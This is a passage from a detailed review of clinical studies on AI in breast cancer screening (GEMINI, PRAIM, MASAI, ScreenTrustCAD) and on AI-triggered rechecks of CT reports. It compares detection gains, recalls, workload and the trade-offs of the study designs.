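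Four of the 11 further cancers had already been through human arbitration. At least one of the original readers had wanted to recall these women, but a third reader had decided against it. In the other seven cases, the AI flagged scans that both readers had agreed not to recall. The four arbitrated cases make it harder to say how much of the gain is due to the AI. A service could send its dismissed arbitration cases to a senior panel without any software, and a panel told to recall subtle changes would probably find some cancers among them. GEMINI had no comparison group reviewed in this way.

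### What ran live and what was simulated

De Vries and colleagues specified 17 workflows in advance, but only the second look described above ran live. They simulated the other 16: the same second look with a stricter operating point, five "triage" workflows in which the AI replaced the second reader on some cases, and ten combinations of triage with a second look. In their primary workflow, one of the combinations, the AI replaces the second reader only when neither the first reader nor the AI flags the case for recall. The AI uses a more sensitive setting for this decision than for its alerts, so a case with an intermediate score still gets two human readers but does not trigger a review.

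The headline result was 10.4% more cancers detected with up to 31% less work. It combines one measured effect with one simulated effect:

| Change from routine double reading | Second look (live) | AI replaces second reader on agreed negatives (simulated) | Both together (headline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | +10.4% | none | +10.4% |
| Women recalled | +11.3% | −12.2% | −0.8% |
| Human readings | +6% | −37% | −31% |

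All of the gain in detection came from the live part of the study, in Aberdeen in 2023, where readers did more work and recalled more women. The reduction in workload appeared only in the simulated part.

The simulation has a solid basis because every woman had two human readings, so the investigators could check how many of the 106 cancers would have been missed without the second reading. None would have been. But the first readers knew that a colleague would also read each case, and they might read differently if they knew that only software would check most of their normal results. The 31% saving also assumes that one person reviews each reopened case. The live panels had two or three people, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%, respectively.

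Another modelled figure appears in the University of Aberdeen's release *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, which lists among the findings that AI could cut the time to notify women from 14 days to three. Gerald Lip, who led the trial, says in the university's earlier release, *More breast cancers detected in first evaluation of breast screening AI*, that the team had modelled this reduction.

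The stricter operating point would have led to 896 reviews and 45 recalls and found 10 of the 11 cancers, or about 90 reviews per cancer. The live setting required 449 more reviews to find one more cancer. A service short of senior readers might reasonably choose the stricter setting. The live AI also flagged more women than planned, 14.6% of those screened compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating it, but the study team did not have time.

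In routine reading, humans also found more cancers during GEMINI than in the earlier study (9.7 versus 8.0 per 1,000 women), while recalling slightly fewer women (4.5% versus 5.0%). De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation, longer gaps between screens after the pandemic, or readers performing better because they knew about the study could explain the rise. This rise of 1.7 per 1,000 is larger than the 1.0 that the AI added, so comparing detection before and after the AI arrived would have greatly overstated the AI's effect. GEMINI avoided this problem by comparing two results for the same women. The change still makes it uncertain how much the AI would add elsewhere. If the study made readers more careful, they left fewer cancers for the AI to find than they would in an ordinary year.

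### A third reader at the consensus meeting

A German screening unit sent the AI's flags to its existing consensus meeting instead of a separate panel. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women there. Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result, and any case that either found suspicious went to the meeting, as usual. The software scored each case's risk from 1 to 10, and every case that scored 10 also went to the meeting. The participants could see the AI's result during the discussion.

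The number of cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The programme found 115 cancers instead of 105. Each additional cancer required 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls, compared with 122 and five in GEMINI. Both programmes needed more discussions per cancer than Norway, where about one in 51 screens on which two human readers disagreed led to a cancer. This is expected, because AI-only flags come after two humans have already found most of the cancers.

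Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) report in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* that Hungarian clinics had used GEMINI's software in the same way since 2021. Three senior radiologists read every flagged case in their larger pilot, but only one did in routine use, when the clinics also made the operating point stricter to limit the workload.

| | AI-only flags reviewed | Recalled | Further cancers | Reviews per further cancer |
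|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, larger pilot | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| GEMINI, live | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| German third reader | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, because each row rests on 10 to 13 cancers. The differences in recalls are harder to attribute to chance. The Hungarian pilot recalled fewer than two women for each additional cancer found, while the German meeting recalled 15. The people who review the flags evidently have different standards for acting on them, and those standards affect the women more than the number of reviews does.

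Lehnen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists. On average, one radiologist and the AI would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, with 1,848 discussions and 704 recalls. Keeping the second radiologist therefore took 15,356 readings to find four or five more cancers, which is more than 3,000 readings for each.

The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, scoring each below 10. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors most breast cancer drugs target. Lehnen and colleagues caution that dropping a reader could mean missing more tumours like these. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to check which cancers a replacement protocol misses as well as how many, even though the case for replacement looks strong.

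### PRAIM's safety net

PRAIM, a much larger German study, put the alert earlier in the process. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them in the AI group. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the software's "safety net" shows an alert with the suspicious area outlined, and the same radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. Accepted cases go to the consensus meeting, which decides on recall.

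The AI still has some influence on the reading, because the software also labels more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A reader who opens a case without that label already knows that the AI did not label it normal.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations (1.5%) scored high enough to trigger the safety net. The alert appeared in only 2,233 of them, because the radiologist had already seen something suspicious in the others. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 cases, nearly half. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer, or one cancer for about every 11 alerts shown.

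This figure is not comparable with GEMINI's 122, because GEMINI's reviews began after the whole human process had cleared the woman, while PRAIM's alert appears as soon as one radiologist has. The other radiologist may already have flagged her or be about to. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but their data do not establish that. The original simulation, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used a baseline even more favourable to the safety net. It compared the safety net with a single radiologist and included only cancers that the screening programme had detected, so every cancer the safety net caught had also been found without it.

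The third-reader study allows a rough guess at how many of the 204 cancers both readers would have missed without the AI. The average radiologist in that study missed about 23 cancers that the AI flagged, and the other radiologist caught 13 of them. If the same proportions held in PRAIM, both readers would have missed about 90 of the 204, which works out to about 25 alerts per additional cancer. The true number of additional cancers may be lower still, since PRAIM's safety net flags only the most suspicious cases, which a second radiologist is also more likely to notice. Even so, 25 alerts per additional cancer would be low, probably mostly because of the strict threshold.

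### When readers choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM did not assign women to the AI group at random. Radiologists could read each examination in either the AI-supported viewer or the ordinary one, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other at the consensus meeting.

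As a result, the AI group had more of the easier cases, with 59.4% of its examinations labelled "normal" compared with 53.3% in the control group. The investigators had not foreseen this and had to replace their planned analysis. The new analysis estimates how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's label, and gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without it. For example, if a pair used the AI viewer for 90% of its "normal" cases, each one read with AI counts for 0.1 and each one read without it counts for 0.9.

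This correction changes the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. It is sensible because the groups differed in both their patients and their radiologists, but the main findings depend on it. Among cases without the "normal" label, radiologists could still have chosen the viewer based on how worrying the images looked, and the model does not account for that. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias by testing a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to +11.6%). This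 is evidence against a large bias, but it does not rule out a bias of several percentage points, and the confidence interval for the detection gain itself starts at 5.7%.

The safety net probably cannot explain the whole gain either. The adjusted difference between the groups is 1.0 per 1,000 women (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The safety net's 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the roughly 90 that may have been truly additional amount to about 0.3. The rest may be due to chance, remaining bias or better use of time, since radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal", 30 seconds on unlabelled ones and 99 seconds on those in the safety net.

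### Which cancers the alerts found

Finding an additional cancer helps a woman only if the cancer would eventually have harmed her and earlier treatment improves her prospects. Some of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. In GEMINI, DCIS made up four of the 11 additional cancers, compared with 23 of the 106 found routinely. In PRAIM, the adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounted for more than half of the total increase in cancers detected. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

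Nine of the ten additional cancers in the third-reader study were invasive, but all nine were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. Seven of the 11 additional cancers in GEMINI were invasive, but only one of those had the highest grade. The other four were DCIS, three of them high-grade. The University of Aberdeen nevertheless describes most of the 11 as invasive and high grade.

Interval cancers would help to show whether the alerts find dangerous cancers earlier or mainly add harmless ones. If they find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer women should be diagnosed with cancer between screens. None of the three studies has this follow-up yet. The Swedish MASAI trial has reported interval cancers, but for a different protocol (HealthDay, *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

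People dismissed 1,290 alerts in GEMINI and 1,156 in PRAIM, and follow-up would also show how often they were wrong to do so. If the 3.9% cancer rate that Warren and colleagues found after overruled AI alerts also held in GEMINI, there would be about 50 cancers among the dismissed alerts, several times the 11 found at the second look. The real number may be far from 50, because GEMINI used different software and a panel instructed to recall subtle changes. Many of those cancers would also have been too faint to justify a recall in 2023.

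## AI deciding how many people read: the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has the interval-cancer follow-up that GEMINI and PRAIM still lack. It tested a different way to reduce radiologists' workload, in which a radiologist reads every mammogram and the AI's score determines whether a second radiologist reads it too. For more than nine in ten women, only one radiologist reads the mammogram.

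### How the score divides the work

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The developers calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.

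For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas. Radiologists see the risk score from the start, but they first read the images without the marks before switching them on. Radiologists make every recall decision, but the investigators told them to recall women with an "extra high risk" label, roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist who knows the score before looking is not giving an independent opinion. Lång and colleagues chose to show the score first because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely.

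### Where disagreements are settled

Radiologists can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them review it and decide together. The reader chooses whether to refer, whereas in AIMS a disagreement automatically went to arbitration. If the AI marks an area and the only reader considers it harmless, that reader can clear the woman, and nobody else reviews the disagreement. When the score is 10, a second radiologist also reads the case, but can see the first one's assessment, as is usual in the region.

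Radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women labeled "extra high risk" despite the instruction. In the interim results, they recalled 189 of 490 such women, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues see no sign of harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. That is good evidence that radiologists were not just accepting the AI's marks. They could also have become less careful with low-scoring images, but any cancers missed as a result would appear only later.

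Those low-scoring images are also where the second reader is gone. If the only reader overlooks a tumour that the AI has scored low, no colleague is there to object. The department also loses a routine comparison between readers, which can reveal that one of them has started to miss things. The interim results give an idea of how many cancers were at stake:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
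|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 72.3 |

For scores of 1 to 7, a second reader would probably have found very few more cancers, unless the first reader and the AI missed the same tumours. The case for a single reader is weaker at scores of 8 and 9, where cancer was nearly as common as in an ordinary screening population. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, while the European Commission's figures imply about one more per 1,000. At those rates, second readers would have found roughly three to six more cancers among the 6,351 women, though the AI's marks may already have led the first reader to some of them. Reading these examinations twice would have reduced the saving in readings from 44% to about 37%.

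### Random assignment and cancer detection

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. It assigned each woman after the radiographer had taken her images, and neither the radiographers nor the women knew the assignment. The radiologists did know, but the same 16 read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. Random assignment removes the need for the kind of statistical correction that PRAIM's results depended on.

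The first analysis was a safety check on 80,033 women. The investigators could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 per 1,000, compared with a usual rate of about 5. That limit was lenient, since detection could fall by more than a third before reaching it. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

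The second analysis, by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), covered all participants. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* reports that 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in the third analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the published rates.

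| | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings, including consensus | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
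| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group detected 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. They did 44% fewer readings, and consensus meetings barely increased, although Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases out of anxiety. The investigators counted readings but did not time them. Most of the readings saved were second readings of low-scoring images, which are probably quicker than average, so the time saved may be somewhat less than 44%.

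The gain in detection was larger late in the trial. For about the last 26,000 women, subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusting it more. But part of the wider gap comes from a lower rate in the control group, and the whole change could be due to chance.

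### Why interval cancers are a better test

A detection rate counts cancers that would never have caused symptoms the same as cancers that would have been fatal. Detecting the harmless kind is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

Of the additional cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that the AI group had no more low-grade DCIS than the control group, but had more triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive (16 versus 6). However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the small, invasive cancers without lymph-node spread as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but small tumours without spread would also be expected if some of the additional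 cancers were harmless.

Interval cancers are more informative because they are usually found through symptoms. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis. Their number should fall if screening catches dangerous tumours earlier, but not if it only finds more harmless ones.

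The same outcome can also reveal harm from dropping the second reader. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran the version of the software used in MASAI on old mammograms. The software gave only 45% of the interval cancers a score of 10. Under the MASAI protocol, most of the others would have had a single reader, who would have known that the AI's score was below 10.

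The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. Its interval cancers also looked somewhat less dangerous. In the AI group, 38 were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of subtypes with a poorer prognosis, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, without a formal test.

About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, comes from the additional cancers detected at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338/(338 + 82). Any additional cancer found at screening raises it, including one that would never have caused harm. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

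By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers to begin with. Some of the difference of 65 may be chance, and the rest would be cancers still undiagnosed in the control group. Some of those would be found at a later screen, and others perhaps never. The next screening round should help separate these possibilities, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

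*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) says that results on both interval cancers and mortality are still awaited. This review appeared in September 2026 but covers literature only to the end of 2025, so it missed the MASAI interval-cancer results published in January. The mortality results are still awaited.

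### What non-inferiority establishes

The investigators decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI-supported process narrowly met this criterion. An increase of more than 18%, or about 0.3 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, is unlikely.

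The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The observed reduction was 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of a third to a rise of 18%, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). Several accounts, including Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), treat the reduction as established. Interval cancers are so rare that confirming a true reduction of 12% would take more than half a million women in each group.

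The margin is a value judgment. At the control group's rate, a 20% margin allows about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. In return, radiologists would do about 91,000 fewer readings. Lång and colleagues say they weighed workload against interval cancers when they set the margin, but a service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably choose a stricter one.

The trial also tested AI at only one reading unit, in Malmö, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Most of the unit's radiologists were experienced, and it recalled only about 2% of women, roughly half the rate in AIMS. A service that recalls more women may find more of the faint cancers without AI, so AI would add less.

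### The same women read three ways: ScreenTrustCAD

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which radiologists often dismissed the AI's flags during consensus discussions, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of all 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The trial did not divide the women into groups. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI's scores and outlines, then decided whether to recall the woman.

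Because the investigators knew who had flagged each case, they could work out what would have reached the discussion with fewer readers:

| Initial readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists (standard) | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

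In this paired design, every woman serves as her own comparison, so differences between groups of women cannot distort the result. This makes it possible to confirm a small gain. The 4% increase with one radiologist and the AI has a confidence interval from 0% to 9%, much narrower than the one in MASAI.

It also shows which cancers each reader contributed. The AI alone flagged 1,898 cases, and discussing them led to 87 recalls and 19 cancers found. That is about 100 discussions for each additional cancer, close to GEMINI's 122. The second radiologist alone flagged another 1,030 cases, which led to 160 recalls and eight cancers found. Replacing that radiologist with the AI would therefore have found 19 additional cancers but missed eight. MASAI cannot measure this trade-off, because nobody knows what a second radiologist would have concluded about the women whose scans only one radiologist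 read.

The AI's outline was in the right place for all 19 Stockholm cancers, whereas many of the AI's boxes around the overruled cancers in AIMS were misplaced. But the Stockholm figure covers only women whom readers agreed to recall after discussion, and a misplaced outline is less likely to persuade readers.

The weakness of the paired design is that three of the four strategies were hypothetical. When only the AI flagged a woman, the people discussing her case knew that two colleagues had cleared her. With one radiologist and the AI, only one colleague would have cleared her, and the group might have recalled more of these women. Dembrower and colleagues think they probably underestimated the AI as a result. The standard strategy also differed from usual practice, because the AI's results were available when the radiologists discussed each other's flags.

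The AI also could not improve how the radiologists read, because they did not see its results until the discussion. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's score and marks while reading, which Hernström and colleagues suggest as one reason for the much larger gain, along with the different software. The 29% gain in MASAI is the effect of the whole protocol, including AI's effect on how people read. The trial cannot separate the effects of the marks, the scores and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases. Ciurescu and colleagues pool MASAI with paired trials and get an average gain of 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain. This average is hard to interpret because the two designs measure different effects.

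The designs differ most over interval cancers. In Stockholm, all three readers assessed every woman. If the AI's flag led to a cancer being found, doctors treated it, so it could no longer appear as an interval cancer under the two-radiologist strategy. Dembrower and colleagues therefore accept that their trial can never compare interval-cancer rates between strategies. MASAI could make this comparison because its two groups received different screening.

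According to AuntMinnie, the researchers plan to follow up women in Stockholm who were cleared by the consensus discussion, and to compare the number of interval cancers in women the AI had flagged with the number in women a radiologist had flagged. If cancers are more common in the women flagged by the AI, the participants in the discussions probably dismissed its flags too readily.

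## Rechecking CT reports that the AI disputes

In breast screening, the decision is delayed until somebody settles the disagreement, but emergency CT rarely allows time for this. One radiologist reads the scan and signs a report, and the treating team acts on it. A recheck therefore usually begins after the report has gone out. The recheck is meant to correct a wrong report before the patient comes to harm.

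### From an unopened result to a corrected report

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes an early procedure of this kind, which a health system ran from March 2020 to September 2022. Software from Aidoc analysed urgent CT scans of adults for bleeding inside the skull, fractures of the neck vertebrae and pulmonary embolism (a clot that blocks an artery in the lung). Radiologists could open the software's result while reading a scan, but did not always do so.

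After the radiologist signs the report, a language-processing program determines whether it is positive or negative for the condition. The quality team gets an automatic email if the report is negative, the AI gives a high probability of a positive finding, and the radiologist never opened the AI's output. A reviewer then rechecks the case. If the radiologist missed something, staff add a correction, called an addendum, to the report and document that they have communicated the finding.

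The procedure rechecks a negative report only if the radiologist did not open the AI's result, so it covers disagreements that the radiologist may not have known about. A radiologist who opened the result and still reported the scan as negative has overruled the AI, and the procedure lets that judgment stand.

Of 111,674 examinations, the AI flagged 12,412 as positive, and only 46 of those met all three conditions and went to the quality team. Reviewers confirmed a missed diagnosis in 26. Staff made the correction within 24 hours of the original report in 85% of cases, presumably 22 of the 26. That is quick for a quality check, but a long delay for a patient with an untreated brain bleed.

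The check required about 18 reviews a year. It took fewer than two reviews to find each miss, compared with 122 for each additional cancer in GEMINI. M. Chekmeyan, the corresponding author, argues in Health Imaging's *Natural language processing can limit report discrepancies between AI and radiologists* that departments should build checks like this into their workflow whenever they introduce AI. Because the check requires so few reviews, this argument is hard to fault.

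### An audit of every disagreement

Northwell Health, a network of hospitals in New York, used a much broader trigger, with experts settling every disagreement between the radiologist and the AI, whichever had found the clot. It ran Aidoc's embolism software on 32,501 CT scans of the lung arteries between September 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists had the AI's result, with a coloured map of the suspected clot, when they wrote their reports. The hospital amended any report that the experts found to be wrong.

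Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports the first results, which were presented at a radiology congress in December 2024. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 708 scans (2.2%). The experts sided with the radiologist on 545 of them (77%) and with the AI on 163 (23%).

The published version gives the AI much less credit. According to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, the AI was right in only 11.3% of disagreements. The last row of this table is calculated from the reported percentages:

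| | Presented in 2024 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all disagreements | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| AI right when only the AI reported a clot | 37% | 14.4% |
| Radiologist right when only the radiologist reported a clot | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| Clots the radiologist missed and the AI found | about 94 | about 27 |

The scans are the same, so the difference must come from how people classified or judged them. In 2024 the reference standard was the verdict of the hospital's own oversight process, whereas Iversen describes an independent review by thoracic radiologists. If the specialists reversed some of the earlier verdicts, the hospital may have amended a few reports that were already correct. Expert judgment is the only reference standard in most of these programmes, and here it appears to have changed the number of missed clots by a factor of three.

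### Looking for what nobody asked about

A recheck can also look for findings unrelated to the reason for the scan. A CT of the lung arteries usually includes part of the liver, and a radiologist searching for a clot may pay little attention to it. Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?* describes a study of 2,573 such scans from a company that reads images remotely for several sites. One program looked for suspicious liver lesions in the images, and another checked whether the report mentioned any. In 136 cases, the first program flagged a lesion that the report did not describe. Radiologists reviewed these cases and confirmed 13 missed lesions.

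Reviewers reread about ten disputed scans for each missed lesion they found. The investigators estimated that without AI they would have had to reread 66 or more. If the 13 missed lesions they found were the only ones, a reviewer picking scans at random would need to read about 198 to find one, so the estimate of 66 appears to allow for lesions that the software also failed to flag. The reviewers did not time themselves, so the number of hours saved is unknown.

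Peer review has traditionally relied on random selection or on colleagues noticing errors, as in the discrepancy meetings in Wigan and Salford. Software can compare every image with its report without identifying who wrote it. This removes one source of awkwardness between colleagues, although the radiologists who confirm the misses may still know whose report they are checking.

### Why the yields differ so much

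Reviewers confirmed 57% of the AI's disputed flags in Cross-Check, while at Northwell the AI was right in 23% or 11% of disagreements. These percentages can't be compared directly as measures of the AI's reliability because they have different denominators. All 46 Cross-Check cases were AI-only flags, but in most Northwell disagreements only the radiologist had reported a clot. When the AI was right in one of those, the radiologist had raised a false alarm rather than missed something.

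Reviewing those cases is still worthwhile. The published percentages imply that about 50 patients at Northwell were reported to have an embolism that the experts did not believe was there. Doctors treat embolism with anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding. Cross-Check could not have found these patients, because a positive report does not trigger it.

When only the AI flagged a finding, it was right in 57% of the Cross-Check cases and in 14% to 37% at Northwell. The remaining gap is probably largely because the Northwell radiologists had the AI's result and could accept its good suggestions before signing, which left mostly bad ones in dispute. Nobody had filtered the Cross-Check flags this way. A later Northwell study fits this explanation. In *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, Russo reports that Aidoc software examined 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms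 (bulges in an artery wall) while its results stayed hidden from the radiologists. Specialists confirmed 55 of its 101 AI-only findings, or 54%.

The match with Cross-Check is partly coincidence, since the yield also depends on the software and the task. The original radiologists had not seen the AI's flags for liver lesions either, yet reviewers confirmed only 10% of those lesions. Even within the aneurysm study, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms among inpatients, but found only four more aneurysms and raised a larger number of false alarms among outpatients. A hospital could reasonably recheck disputed reports for inpatients but not for outpatients.

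When the criteria for rechecking a report are very broad, most rechecks are unnecessary. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* counted any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules, which are small spots in the lung. By that definition, the AI and the report disagreed on 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist agreed with the report on all but two of them. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an external radiologist reviewed 5,289 disagreements on X-rays and sent 47 back to the hospitals, which confirmed 35 as relevant misses.

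| Recheck | What triggers a review | Images | Reviews | Confirmed misses | Reviews per miss | Misses per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Check | Negative report, positive AI, AI result unopened | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Embolism audit (2026 figures) | Any disagreement | 32,501 | about 710 | about 27 | 26 | 8 |
| Liver lesions | Lesion found by AI, none in report | 2,573 | 136 | 13 | 10 | 51 |
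| Brain aneurysms, AI hidden | Any disagreement | 3,856 | about 140 | 55 | 3 | 143 |
| Chest X-rays | Any difference between AI and report | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 | 14 |

Cross-Check needed very few reviews per miss, but it also found the fewest misses for its size. Its low figure in the last column does not show that its radiologists were unusually careful. Radiologists at Northwell rejected roughly 6% to 8% of the AI's positive results. If those in Cross-Check rejected 6% of theirs, they disputed about 775 flags, of which only 46 reached the quality team. If 14% of the rest were real, as in the published audit, the procedure left about 100 missed diagnoses undetected, four times as many as it found. This estimate is rough, because the audit covered one condition and Cross-Check covered three, but it suggests that flags radiologists deliberately overrule deserve some checking too. A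 department could start with a random sample of them.

Some disagreements also arise only because a language program misreads the radiologist's report. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* found 17 disagreements in 1,534 heart scans, and a second reading confirmed an embolism in 12. In two of the 12, the radiologist had reported the embolism, but the language program failed to recognise it in the text. The opposite error, reading a negative report as positive, would stop Cross-Check from sending an email.

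### Misses that never trigger a review

None of these procedures can find a diagnosis that both the radiologist and the AI missed, but we can guess how many there were in the aneurysm study because the radiologists and the AI worked independently. The reported percentages imply that both found 110 aneurysms, the AI alone found 55 and the radiologists alone found 30. The AI therefore found 110 of the 140 that radiologists found, or 79%. If it also found 79% of the aneurysms that radiologists missed, then radiologists missed 70, and the AI missed 15 of those. The true number missed by both is probably higher, since small aneurysms are hard for both to detect.

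The same calculation does not work for the embolism audit, because the radiologists there had seen the AI's answers. Iversen quotes a sensitivity of 99.2% for them. Since the experts reviewed only disagreements, this figure rests on the assumption that the radiologist and the AI never missed the same clot.

In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, a study of scans ordered for other reasons, the AI flagged 65.6% of embolisms in the scans it analysed, but it did not analyse 21.3% of eligible scans. If the radiologist overlooks a clot in an unanalysed scan, a protocol based on disagreement will not trigger a recheck, because there is no AI result to compare with the report.

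Blinded review of reports, whether or not the radiologist and the AI disagreed, can catch errors they share, such as a tumour missed in an AI draft that the radiologist then signed. Aidoc used this kind of review in 2026 to evaluate First Read, software that drafts a whole report for the radiologist to edit. Specialists rated more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of the CT reports written with the software and 4.4% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

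In *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which also makes report-drafting software, compared its AI's findings with existing reports for 237,905 examinations. Blinded panels reviewed a random sample of cases in which the AI, the radiologist or both had flagged something. The AI increased the number of confirmed findings on CT by an average of 40.9% across 35 conditions. The sampling can reveal false alarms raised by both the AI and the radiologist, but not findings that both missed.

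### Harm averted and change over time

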